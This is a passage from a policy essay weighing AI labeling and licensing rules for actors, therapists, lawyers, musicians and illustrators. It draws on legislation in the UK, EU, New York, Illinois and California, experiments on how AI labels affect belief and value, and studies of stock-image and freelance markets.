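The cases aren't independent either. SAG-AFTRA took part in three of the four binding wins since 2023 and backed the journalists' bill. It also pushed for a 2024 California bill on replicas of dead performers, according to ABC7's *CA law poised create penalties for digitally cloning dead performers without consent* (2024). Perhaps campaigns win when a large union with famous members, experienced lobbyists and political allies in Sacramento runs them. That would explain the recent wins about as well as the explanations above.

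Nearly all the cases are American, and American law is unusual in how it protects advertising and in how much it leaves to the states. The table also includes only campaigns that reporters covered, so it would miss a translators' association that wrote to a ministry and never got a reply. Only the margarine campaign has a known outcome, so the other rows show what campaigners formally obtained, not whether it helped them.

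A handful of cases is enough to show that a profession can win binding rules without being able to strike, and that a good consumer argument can fail. We can learn more by studying campaigns and laws where one of the usual factors was missing.

### The British coalition

In January 2026 the actors' union Equity and four societies of authors, illustrators, musicians and photographers published a joint report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*. The five British organizations together represent over 80,000 people, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. They complained about a lack of consent, and the photographers' press release, AOP's *Brave New World?* (2026), calls generative AI "industrial-scale theft".

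The organizations wanted the government to make AI companies license and pay for work instead of scraping it, and to hold them accountable for how they use it. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* says the report used evidence from over 10,000 creators. Much of it came from the organizations' own surveys, so it is better evidence of what their members fear than of how much income they have lost to AI.

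Baroness Kidron, a filmmaker in the House of Lords, wrote the foreword. In 2025 she had tried and failed to add transparency duties for AI developers to a data bill. Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* quotes her as writing that there was "no special pleading here" because AI companies were taking private property that British law already protected.

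By mid-2026 the coalition had won few firm commitments. It lacked most of what helped the American unions. Equity can strike against a theatre or a broadcaster, but not against an AI company that has copied an actor's recordings from the internet, because the company doesn't employ her. Licensing is also close to the most expensive demand creators could make, and the government wanted an AI industry too.

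But British creators did gain something the table doesn't show. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favoured letting AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out, according to IFOW, a research institute that studies work. In March 2026 ministers published a report on copyright, which the law firm Proskauer's *Q&A* (2026) interprets as a shift away from such developer-friendly proposals. The report left open how a developer could lawfully gather enough training data.

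Creators had been protesting for more than a year by then, so a report published less than two months earlier can't explain much of the result. But they had an easier task than the American actors who wanted a label on advertisements. The creators were defending existing British copyright law, which would stay the same if the government did nothing, while the actors got nothing until a legislature acted.

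### Professions that already need a license

Illinois has long decided who may practice as a therapist, and in August 2025 it also restricted the use of AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect emotions, or write treatment plans without their review.

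Illinois's rule that only humans may provide therapy is much stricter than anything the actors won. It passed unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), the state department that licenses therapists. The department enforces the rule with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, whereas New York's label law put no official in charge of enforcement.

The state's social workers lobbied for the act with support from the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state medical society. Their association, NASW-IL (2025), cited a chatbot that told a journalist it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab. It also called the law "a win for our profession, for our clients".

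Therapists' existing licensing rules made the campaign easier. Legislators had already accepted that unqualified therapists can hurt people, and an office already existed to investigate them. Legislators only had to add that software counted as unqualified. The limits of the act are still hard to draw, because it exempts self-help material that doesn't "purport to offer therapy". The maker of a chatbot that comforts lonely people without using the word "therapy" will presumably claim that exemption.

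California's lawyers got a rule without much of a campaign. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the law Newsom signed on September 30, under which an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Lawyers must check what AI produces, keep clients' secrets out of systems that outsiders can read, and tell the court when they have used AI on a document they submit. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a brief before it is filed.

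A senator sponsored the bill himself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Attorneys, arbitrators, judicial officers, and alternative resolution providers* (2026) lists a privacy group, a labor union and a technology-reform group in support, and no association of lawyers. The only listed opponent was the American Arbitration Association, which offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes and faced new limits on arbitrators under the bill. The paper also describes a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented, and a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving material that AI had made up.

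Lawyers had little reason to campaign, because California already forbids unlicensed people to practice law. SB 574 mostly adds duties for lawyers. The experience of both professions suggests that an existing license is more useful than the power to strike, at least for keeping machines out. Actors can't easily rely on licensing, since no state licenses acting and few people would want one to.

### Labels that no profession sponsored

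Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that make AI generators to mark everything their systems produce in a form that software can read, though systems already on sale had until December 2. Companies that use the generators must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission says that by the end of July about 190 organizations had signed its voluntary code on how to comply.

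Creators' organizations seem to have made few public demands about these labels. In July 2025, a coalition of European rightsholders protested over a different part of the act, on the disclosure of training data (IFPI, *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders*, 2025). Rightsholders did take part in drafting the labeling code, along with industry, academics and civil society groups, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

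The campaigns won more than they seem to have asked for. Reed Smith explains that under the European Commission's final guidelines, a realistic portrait of an invented person can count as a deepfake, and filmmakers must disclose AI-generated actors, digital replicas and de-aging. New York's and California's label laws don't cover films. European films may use a lighter form of disclosure, but advertisers rarely can. The guidelines may also cover invented dubbing voices, which the AI Act's wording seems to leave out.

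New York's bill and European law treat AI-written news differently. An AI-written budget summary that an editor has checked but not rewritten would need a label under the bill but not under European law. The European exemption at least encourages editors to check AI text, but it doesn't help the reporter who might have written the summary.

Europe's visible label covers only deepfakes and certain text, so a generated piano track will probably carry a hidden mark but no notice to the listener. Musicians therefore got less than the trade press told them they would. Hypebot's *The Era of Unlabeled AI Content in Europe Is Ending* (2026) announced that "AI-generated content should no longer be anonymous".

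Senator Josh Becker introduced California's AI Transparency Act to fight fake pornography, scams and election deception. Its first part, SB 942, passed in 2024. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) opposed an early version that required visible watermarks on everything and a state registry of generators. The final act has no registry, makes the visible mark optional and exempts professionally made films, television and games. By the time the governor signed it, Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content* reported no opposition.

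The second part, AB 853, followed in 2025 and extends the act to platforms and cameras. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes a May 2025 draft that covered every camera, phone and voice recorder a company made for sale in the state. The draft also required a clear indicator whenever the device attached provenance data. The final law covers only devices first produced for sale from 2028. These devices must attach provenance data by default, as far as technically feasible. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

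This time the concessions didn't end the opposition. TechNet (2025) still predicted higher costs "with little demonstrated benefit", but the bill became law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists the bill's supporters, including Consumer Reports and Truepic, a company that sells tools for verifying pictures. They include no organization of photographers, actors or writers. The record companies' trade body, the RIAA, is listed as an opponent. Ten months later, it proposed voluntary labels of its own.

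Photographers nevertheless stand to gain from AB 853. From January 1, 2027, it bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from uploads, where technically feasible. Such stripping has kept signed news pictures from reaching readers with that data intact.

On June 16, 2026, one Assembly committee considered both the actors' label bill and SB 1000, Becker's update to his own act. SB 1000 proposed to remove even the optional visible mark. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes his reason, that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic". The actors' bill required a notice that every viewer could see or hear. The union's sponsorship probably accounts for much of that difference, although the EU requires visible labels on deepfakes, apparently without a union having to ask for them.

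## How to tell protection of the public from protection of a profession

Ashby wanted visible labels to prevent deception, while Becker thought labels lead people to trust unlabeled content. Researchers have tested both predictions on thousands of people.

### What labels do to belief

A label can help only the people who notice it. MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed 900 Americans AI-generated video advertisements with one of four labels or with none, according to Marketing Dive. Without a label, 36 percent realized that AI had made the advertisement. An icon raised that to 38 percent, text in the first three seconds to 46 percent, and text shown throughout to 49 percent. The most prominent label made the difference for roughly one viewer in eight, and about half the viewers who saw it still didn't realize that AI had made the advertisement.

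Labels on social media are probably easier to miss. In Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School says many platforms deliberately make them hard to spot. He cites Meta figures suggesting that only about six users in 100,000 engaged with its AI labels. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a notice of the picture's origin. Readers remembered the origin poorly afterwards, and their demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed.

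Labels reduce belief in false claims. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In two experiments, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A gap of 0.25 means the average person who saw a label was more skeptical than about 60 percent of those who didn't. In the first experiment, the label "manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for "AI-generated".

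Every post in those experiments was misleading, so disbelief was always the right response. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge a mixture of true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. When a false claim came with an AI image, people recognized it as false 84.9 percent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 percent if it didn't. But labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, and believe more of the false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 for people who saw no labels, on a scale where zero means guessing. Three-quarters of the participants still wanted labels on real social media.

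Becker's worry is also correct, though the effect is small. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (April 2025), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI images, and labeled three of the AI images for some of the users. The labeled images seemed about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic, and the unlabeled ones seemed more authentic by about a fifth as much.

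If those effects stayed the same regardless of how many images were labeled, labels would reduce total belief in AI images only if more than one in six had a label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent of the AI content its tester posted, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or one in seven. Instagram's labels may therefore have increased belief in AI images about as much as they reduced it. The real threshold is probably lower than one in six, because people who rarely see labels have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

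A label that people notice and believe may still leave much of the deception in place. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a fake video of an invented local official admitting to taking a bribe, and asked viewers to rate his guilt from −3 to +3. In the second of three experiments, with 275 participants, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the fake without a warning, 0.62 among those who had first read that this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among those who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect.

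The groups in that experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, and since the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story. But the result is a reason not to expect much from a label on an acne commercial, since a shopper can read that the ad shows no human performer and still be impressed by the clear skin.

AI labels seem to make people doubt the labeled content but do little to make them more distrustful in general. In 2024, Altay and Gilardi found that people judged headlines labeled as AI-generated less accurate, even when the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a random sample of 3,861 British adults with an article on universal basic income. A line saying that ChatGPT had generated the article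 lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale, but did not change readers' support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation. The line lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had just read an explanation of generative AI, so the effect may shrink as people grow used to the technology.

### What labels do to value

People also value identical work less when they think a machine made it. Horton, White and Iyengar found this for pictures in 2023, and found that pictures credited to people seemed more creative when shown next to ones credited to AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes later experiments with similar results. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning if the caption said AI had generated them. In the Copenhagen study, two experiments with almost 700 people, labeling a post AI-generated reduced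 emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and about 27 points for informative ones. The reduction was roughly half as large when the label said AI had only enhanced the post.

The advertising evidence matters most for actors. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19 percent more clicks than ones by human experts, and that disclosing the AI use cut clicks by 31.5 percent. If both figures apply to the same advertisements, an AI-made one would get at most 119 clicks for every 100 that a human-made one gets, and about 82 with a disclosure. *AI in disguise* covers more than 16 billion showings of display advertisements on a commercial platform, and found that those with AI images got more clicks than those with human-made images only if the AI images didn't look like AI.

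MediaScience found that labels did not appear to reduce the main measures of an advertisement's success, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform, so it has a reason to reassure advertisers who are nervous about AI. The finding may still be right, since a label that informs only one viewer in eight can't put off many viewers.

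A lost click doesn't show whether the label helped the shopper. The label is useful to someone who wants to buy from companies that hire actors, but it misleads someone who concludes that the face cream doesn't work just because a program made the picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants seem to have made this mistake, treating the label as a sign that the claim was false. The reason for using AI also matters. In an experiment by Li and Lu, described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), people reacted better to generated news pictures if the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than if it said it was saving money. Some of the penalty may therefore be disapproval of replacing people, which a shopper is entitled to feel.

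### A picture shop that let AI in

In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would sell AI images if sellers labeled them. For legal reasons, it excluded AI images from categories involving brand names, so Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, could compare the categories that allowed AI images with those that didn't. They found that AI images took sales from other images but enlarged the market.

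A summary of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026, in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), puts the increase in total sales at 82 percent, up from 39 percent in the earlier paper. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent, and the number of artists actively producing them fell by 29 percent. The quality of new images rose by about 10 percent, on a measure that predicts sales from how an image looks.

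Buyers seem to have gained because they had more and better pictures to choose from. The gain did not come from lower prices, since the marketplace sets prices uniformly. It is limited because, according to the newer summary, AI images cluster closely together. Goldberg and Lam did not attempt a full accounting of costs and benefits.

The sellers had to label every AI image, and buyers bought them anyway. A business that needs a picture of a woman at a gas pump apparently doesn't much mind who made it. Labels therefore can't protect illustrators' income in a market like this one, even if everyone obeys the rule. Requiring consent may help a little more. In categories that mostly show people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone recognizable, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 20 percent, compared with 24 percent elsewhere.

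Illustrators have also lost attention on Pixiv, an anime and manga art site where nobody pays for each picture. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that after the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who didn't rely on AI uploaded less and their posts attracted fewer bookmarks. Those who drew characters popular with AI users reduced their uploads most. Comic artists, who have to keep a character consistent from panel to panel, were less affected.

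The evidence on freelance earnings supports the same conclusion, but the measured losses are smaller than the public argument might suggest. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews a study in which freelancers in exposed writing occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less after ChatGPT's release. Translators lost work, while web developers gained it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites evidence that clients advertised 21 percent fewer writing and coding jobs and 17 percent fewer image-making jobs. Both sets of figures can be right, because some freelancers left the platforms and the rest shared the remaining work.

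Skill has offered little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than others. Much of this research covers the period soon after ChatGPT appeared, so it probably understates the effects of current systems.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an early study of a Chinese art platform, found that orders became 64 percent cheaper after generative AI arrived, while artists' total revenue rose by 56 percent. Many of the original artists could still have lost income, but campaigners can't assume that cheaper pictures mean poorer artists.

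### Six questions to ask about a rule

Campaigners' speeches are poor evidence of whom a rule is for, because everyone has learned to mention the public. The rule's terms and effects are better evidence. These six questions can be answered without guessing at anyone's motives:

1. Does the rule apply only where someone could be misled to their cost? Pink margarine failed this test because the dye put off buyers who knew exactly what they were buying.
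2. Does it bind the profession's own use of AI? Professionals often have something to disclose. Most of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market.
3. Would a lighter rule do as well? If a notice would give the public everything that a ban gives it, the ban needs some other justification.
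4. Does the rule raise the rival's price or move money, and to whom?
5. Do people with no stake support it? They may be wrong, but they don't profit from being wrong.
6. Does the promised public benefit appear? This question takes time to answer, so legislators should decide in advance what they would count as success.

Here is how four rules that have come up in earlier sections fare:

| Question | New York's advertising label | The 1.5-session fee | Consent rights over voices | Barring AI tracks from streaming |
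|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where someone could be misled to their cost? | No. It covers a generated performer who says nothing false | No. Viewers' beliefs don't matter to it | No, but it covers only copies of identifiable people | No. It would remove accurately labeled tracks |
| Binds the profession's own use of AI? | Only partly. An actor's digital replica needs no label | Yes, but actors collect the fees for their own replicas | Yes. Voice actors may not clone each other either | Yes. Musicians' own generated tracks would go too |
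| Would a lighter rule do as well? | Probably, if the aim is to prevent deception about products | No. It already costs far less than hiring an actor | Not for living people, though heirs' rights could be shorter | Yes. Listeners could filter the tracks out |
| Raises the rival's price or moves money? | Raises it indirectly, if labels cost clicks | Both. The money goes to the union's benefit plans | Moves money to the person copied | Removes the rival and leaves its royalties to others |
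| Support from people with no stake? | Yes, for California's similar law | None evident | Yes, though others oppose the federal bill | Some, but most listeners wouldn't even filter |
| Public benefit appears? | Nobody has measured it | It promised the public none | For some people copied, rarely for fraud victims | Little beyond what a filter would give |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, since a rule can fail five questions harmlessly and fail the sixth disastrously.

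New York's label for synthetic performers has a mixed record. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to label depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone. The law also treats two similar deceptions differently. A brand that generates an invented woman praising a cream must label the ad. A brand that pays an actress for the use of her replica and generates the same speech doesn't have to under this law, even if she has never used the cream. A law meant only to protect viewers would require a label on both ads, but this one requires it only when the brand uses an invented performer instead of paying a real one.

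The label does have support from groups with no acting jobs to protect. Supporters listed in the Assembly privacy committee's paper on California's bill include Common Sense Media, which advises families about media, and a technology project of the good-government group Common Cause.

Advertisers could accidentally supply the missing evidence about the law's benefits. Their trade body warned that they might have to run the same commercial with a label in New York and without one elsewhere. If some of them do, researchers can compare the two audiences. Fewer refunds and complaints in New York would suggest that the label helps shoppers, but lower sales alone would not, because they could result from stigma.

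The 1.5-session fee is the easiest to classify, because the contract states that the fee concerns economics. Under the more likely reading of its terms, a synthetic performer is still far cheaper than a human over a year, so the fee won't save many jobs. It mainly moves money into health and retirement plans, a reasonable goal for a union. Advertisers agreed to the fee, and it doesn't apply to those who haven't signed the contract.

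Consent rights do best, although they fail the deception question as written. That question covers only harm to the audience, but cloning a narrator's voice harms the narrator even if every listener knows about it. Consent rights also don't restrict synthetic voices that copy nobody. Those voices are voice actors' most serious competitor, so a trade that wanted only to suppress competition would have designed the rights to cover them.

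Existing law doesn't make rules on digital replicas unnecessary. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, writes that publicity and copyright law do not adequately protect people against replicas, though advertising law helps where a replica deceives consumers. Protzmann works for a body that reviews advertising claims, not for performers. The parts of the rules for estates and record labels are the hardest to defend as public protection.

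Barring AI tracks from streaming does worst. By Deezer's figures, people listening to AI music accounted for at most 0.45 percent of streams, excluding likely fraud. If those tracks disappeared and nobody listened less, a musician who earned $1,000 a year from the service would gain about $4.50. Listeners curious about AI songs would lose the chance to try them. The musicians could reply that they want the rule in place before AI music becomes popular and harder to remove. That is shrewd, but they would be conceding that the rule is meant to stop people from listening to something they may come to like.

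### The advertisers' amendment

The same questions apply to proposals from the other side. TechNet's amendment to SB 1050 would have limited labels to cases of material deception. It fully passes the deception question, but it would have added nothing, because California's false advertising law already covers those cases.

Judged by its financial effects, the amendment looks as self-interested as anything the actors proposed. Suppose a human-made advertisement gets 10,000 clicks from a million views. On NYU Stern's figures, an AI-made one could get up to 11,900 without a label and about 8,150 with one. An advertiser whose AI-generated spokeswoman says nothing false would therefore gain as many as 3,750 clicks per million views from the amendment. TechNet's letter discusses label fatigue, litigation and good-faith error, but not these extra clicks.

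TechNet's letter also made a better proposal, to exempt synthetic performers used for "illustrative or thematic purposes" who neither endorse the product nor make a material representation about it. Advertisers could have left a blurry crowd in the background unlabeled but would still have had to label an invented woman who recommends a cream, even if everything she says is true. A law with this exemption would therefore require more of advertisers than existing law does, mainly in cases where viewers might rely on the performer. Advertisers would gain financially from not having to label mood pieces, but shoppers would lose little. TechNet undermined the proposal by also asking for the materiality standard, which would have made the exemption almost redundant.

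### Why motive doesn't settle merit

An argument can be sound even if the person making it has a selfish motive. If a generated teenager's clear skin misleads people who buy acne cream, it does so whether or not an actor wanted the part. In California, SAG-AFTRA was open about its own interest, telling the committee that transparency "also protects our creative community". The advertisers' interest in clicks also doesn't show that a stadium full of generated fans needs a label.

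A source's motive matters when the public can't easily check a claim. It makes no difference who says that a definition covers background figures, because anyone can check. But few people can check how many jobs a union's members have lost, or how a company chose the advertisements in its experiment. Claims like these deserve more scrutiny when they come from someone who profits from them, though independent replication is a better test than suspicion.

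The six questions are also tilted toward one view of government, in which protecting consumers is a public aim and protecting workers is a suspect motive. Many voters want governments to do both. New York's film tax credit openly supports jobs, and its supporters don't need to claim that it protects viewers. Legislators could also defend a charge on synthetic performers as a way to protect jobs.

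There is a serious case for protecting a profession. In the invented example of a label rule, shoppers lost more than actors gained. But that comparison treats a shopper's dollar as equal to a dollar that keeps someone in the career they trained for, and most people don't think those are equal. In the stock-image case, if buyers gain from AI images while the people whose pictures helped to train the systems lose sales, it also seems fair for some of the gain to go to those people.

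Anyone who openly defends a rule as protecting livelihoods also has to explain why these workers deserve help more than others. Translators were among the freelancers who clearly lost work after ChatGPT appeared, but none of the campaigns that have won binding rules was theirs. They have no famous members to promote their cause. Once legislators admit they are protecting jobs, they have to compare actors with translators and call-center workers, and ask whether wage insurance or a tax-funded grant would help more people at lower cost. They can avoid that comparison by justifying a label only as consumer protection.

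The hardest cases arise because audiences may value human origin for its own sake. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though saying so did not commit them to paying. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when works are unlabeled, people tend to credit the ones they like to human makers, whatever the real source, so some of their enjoyment may depend on a false belief about who made the work.

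The fact that the pictures are identical isn't enough to make this preference a prejudice. A fan who treasures a handwritten letter from a novelist would rightly feel cheated by a perfect machine copy, because the maker is part of what she is buying. The same is true of people who commission hand-drawn characters, so a secretly generated one misleads and harms them even if it is lovely. Any judgment about whether they were deceived should take that harm into account.

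Buyers' preference for human-made work justifies truthful marks and labels more easily than it justifies bans or fees. A label lets buyers who care who made something choose accordingly, without taking the choice away from buyers who don't care. Makridis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, arguing from research on artists' work that credible information about origin becomes economically important if audiences value human work.

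Even in a perfectly honest market, labels help people choose human work only while somebody still produces it. Goldberg and Lam found that production in small niche categories shifted almost completely to AI. A buyer who preferred a photograph by a person would have had little to choose from, like the cinemagoers of 1930 who missed the orchestra. In such markets, a grant for people who keep making the work would preserve the choice, and buyers who prefer the AI version could still buy it.
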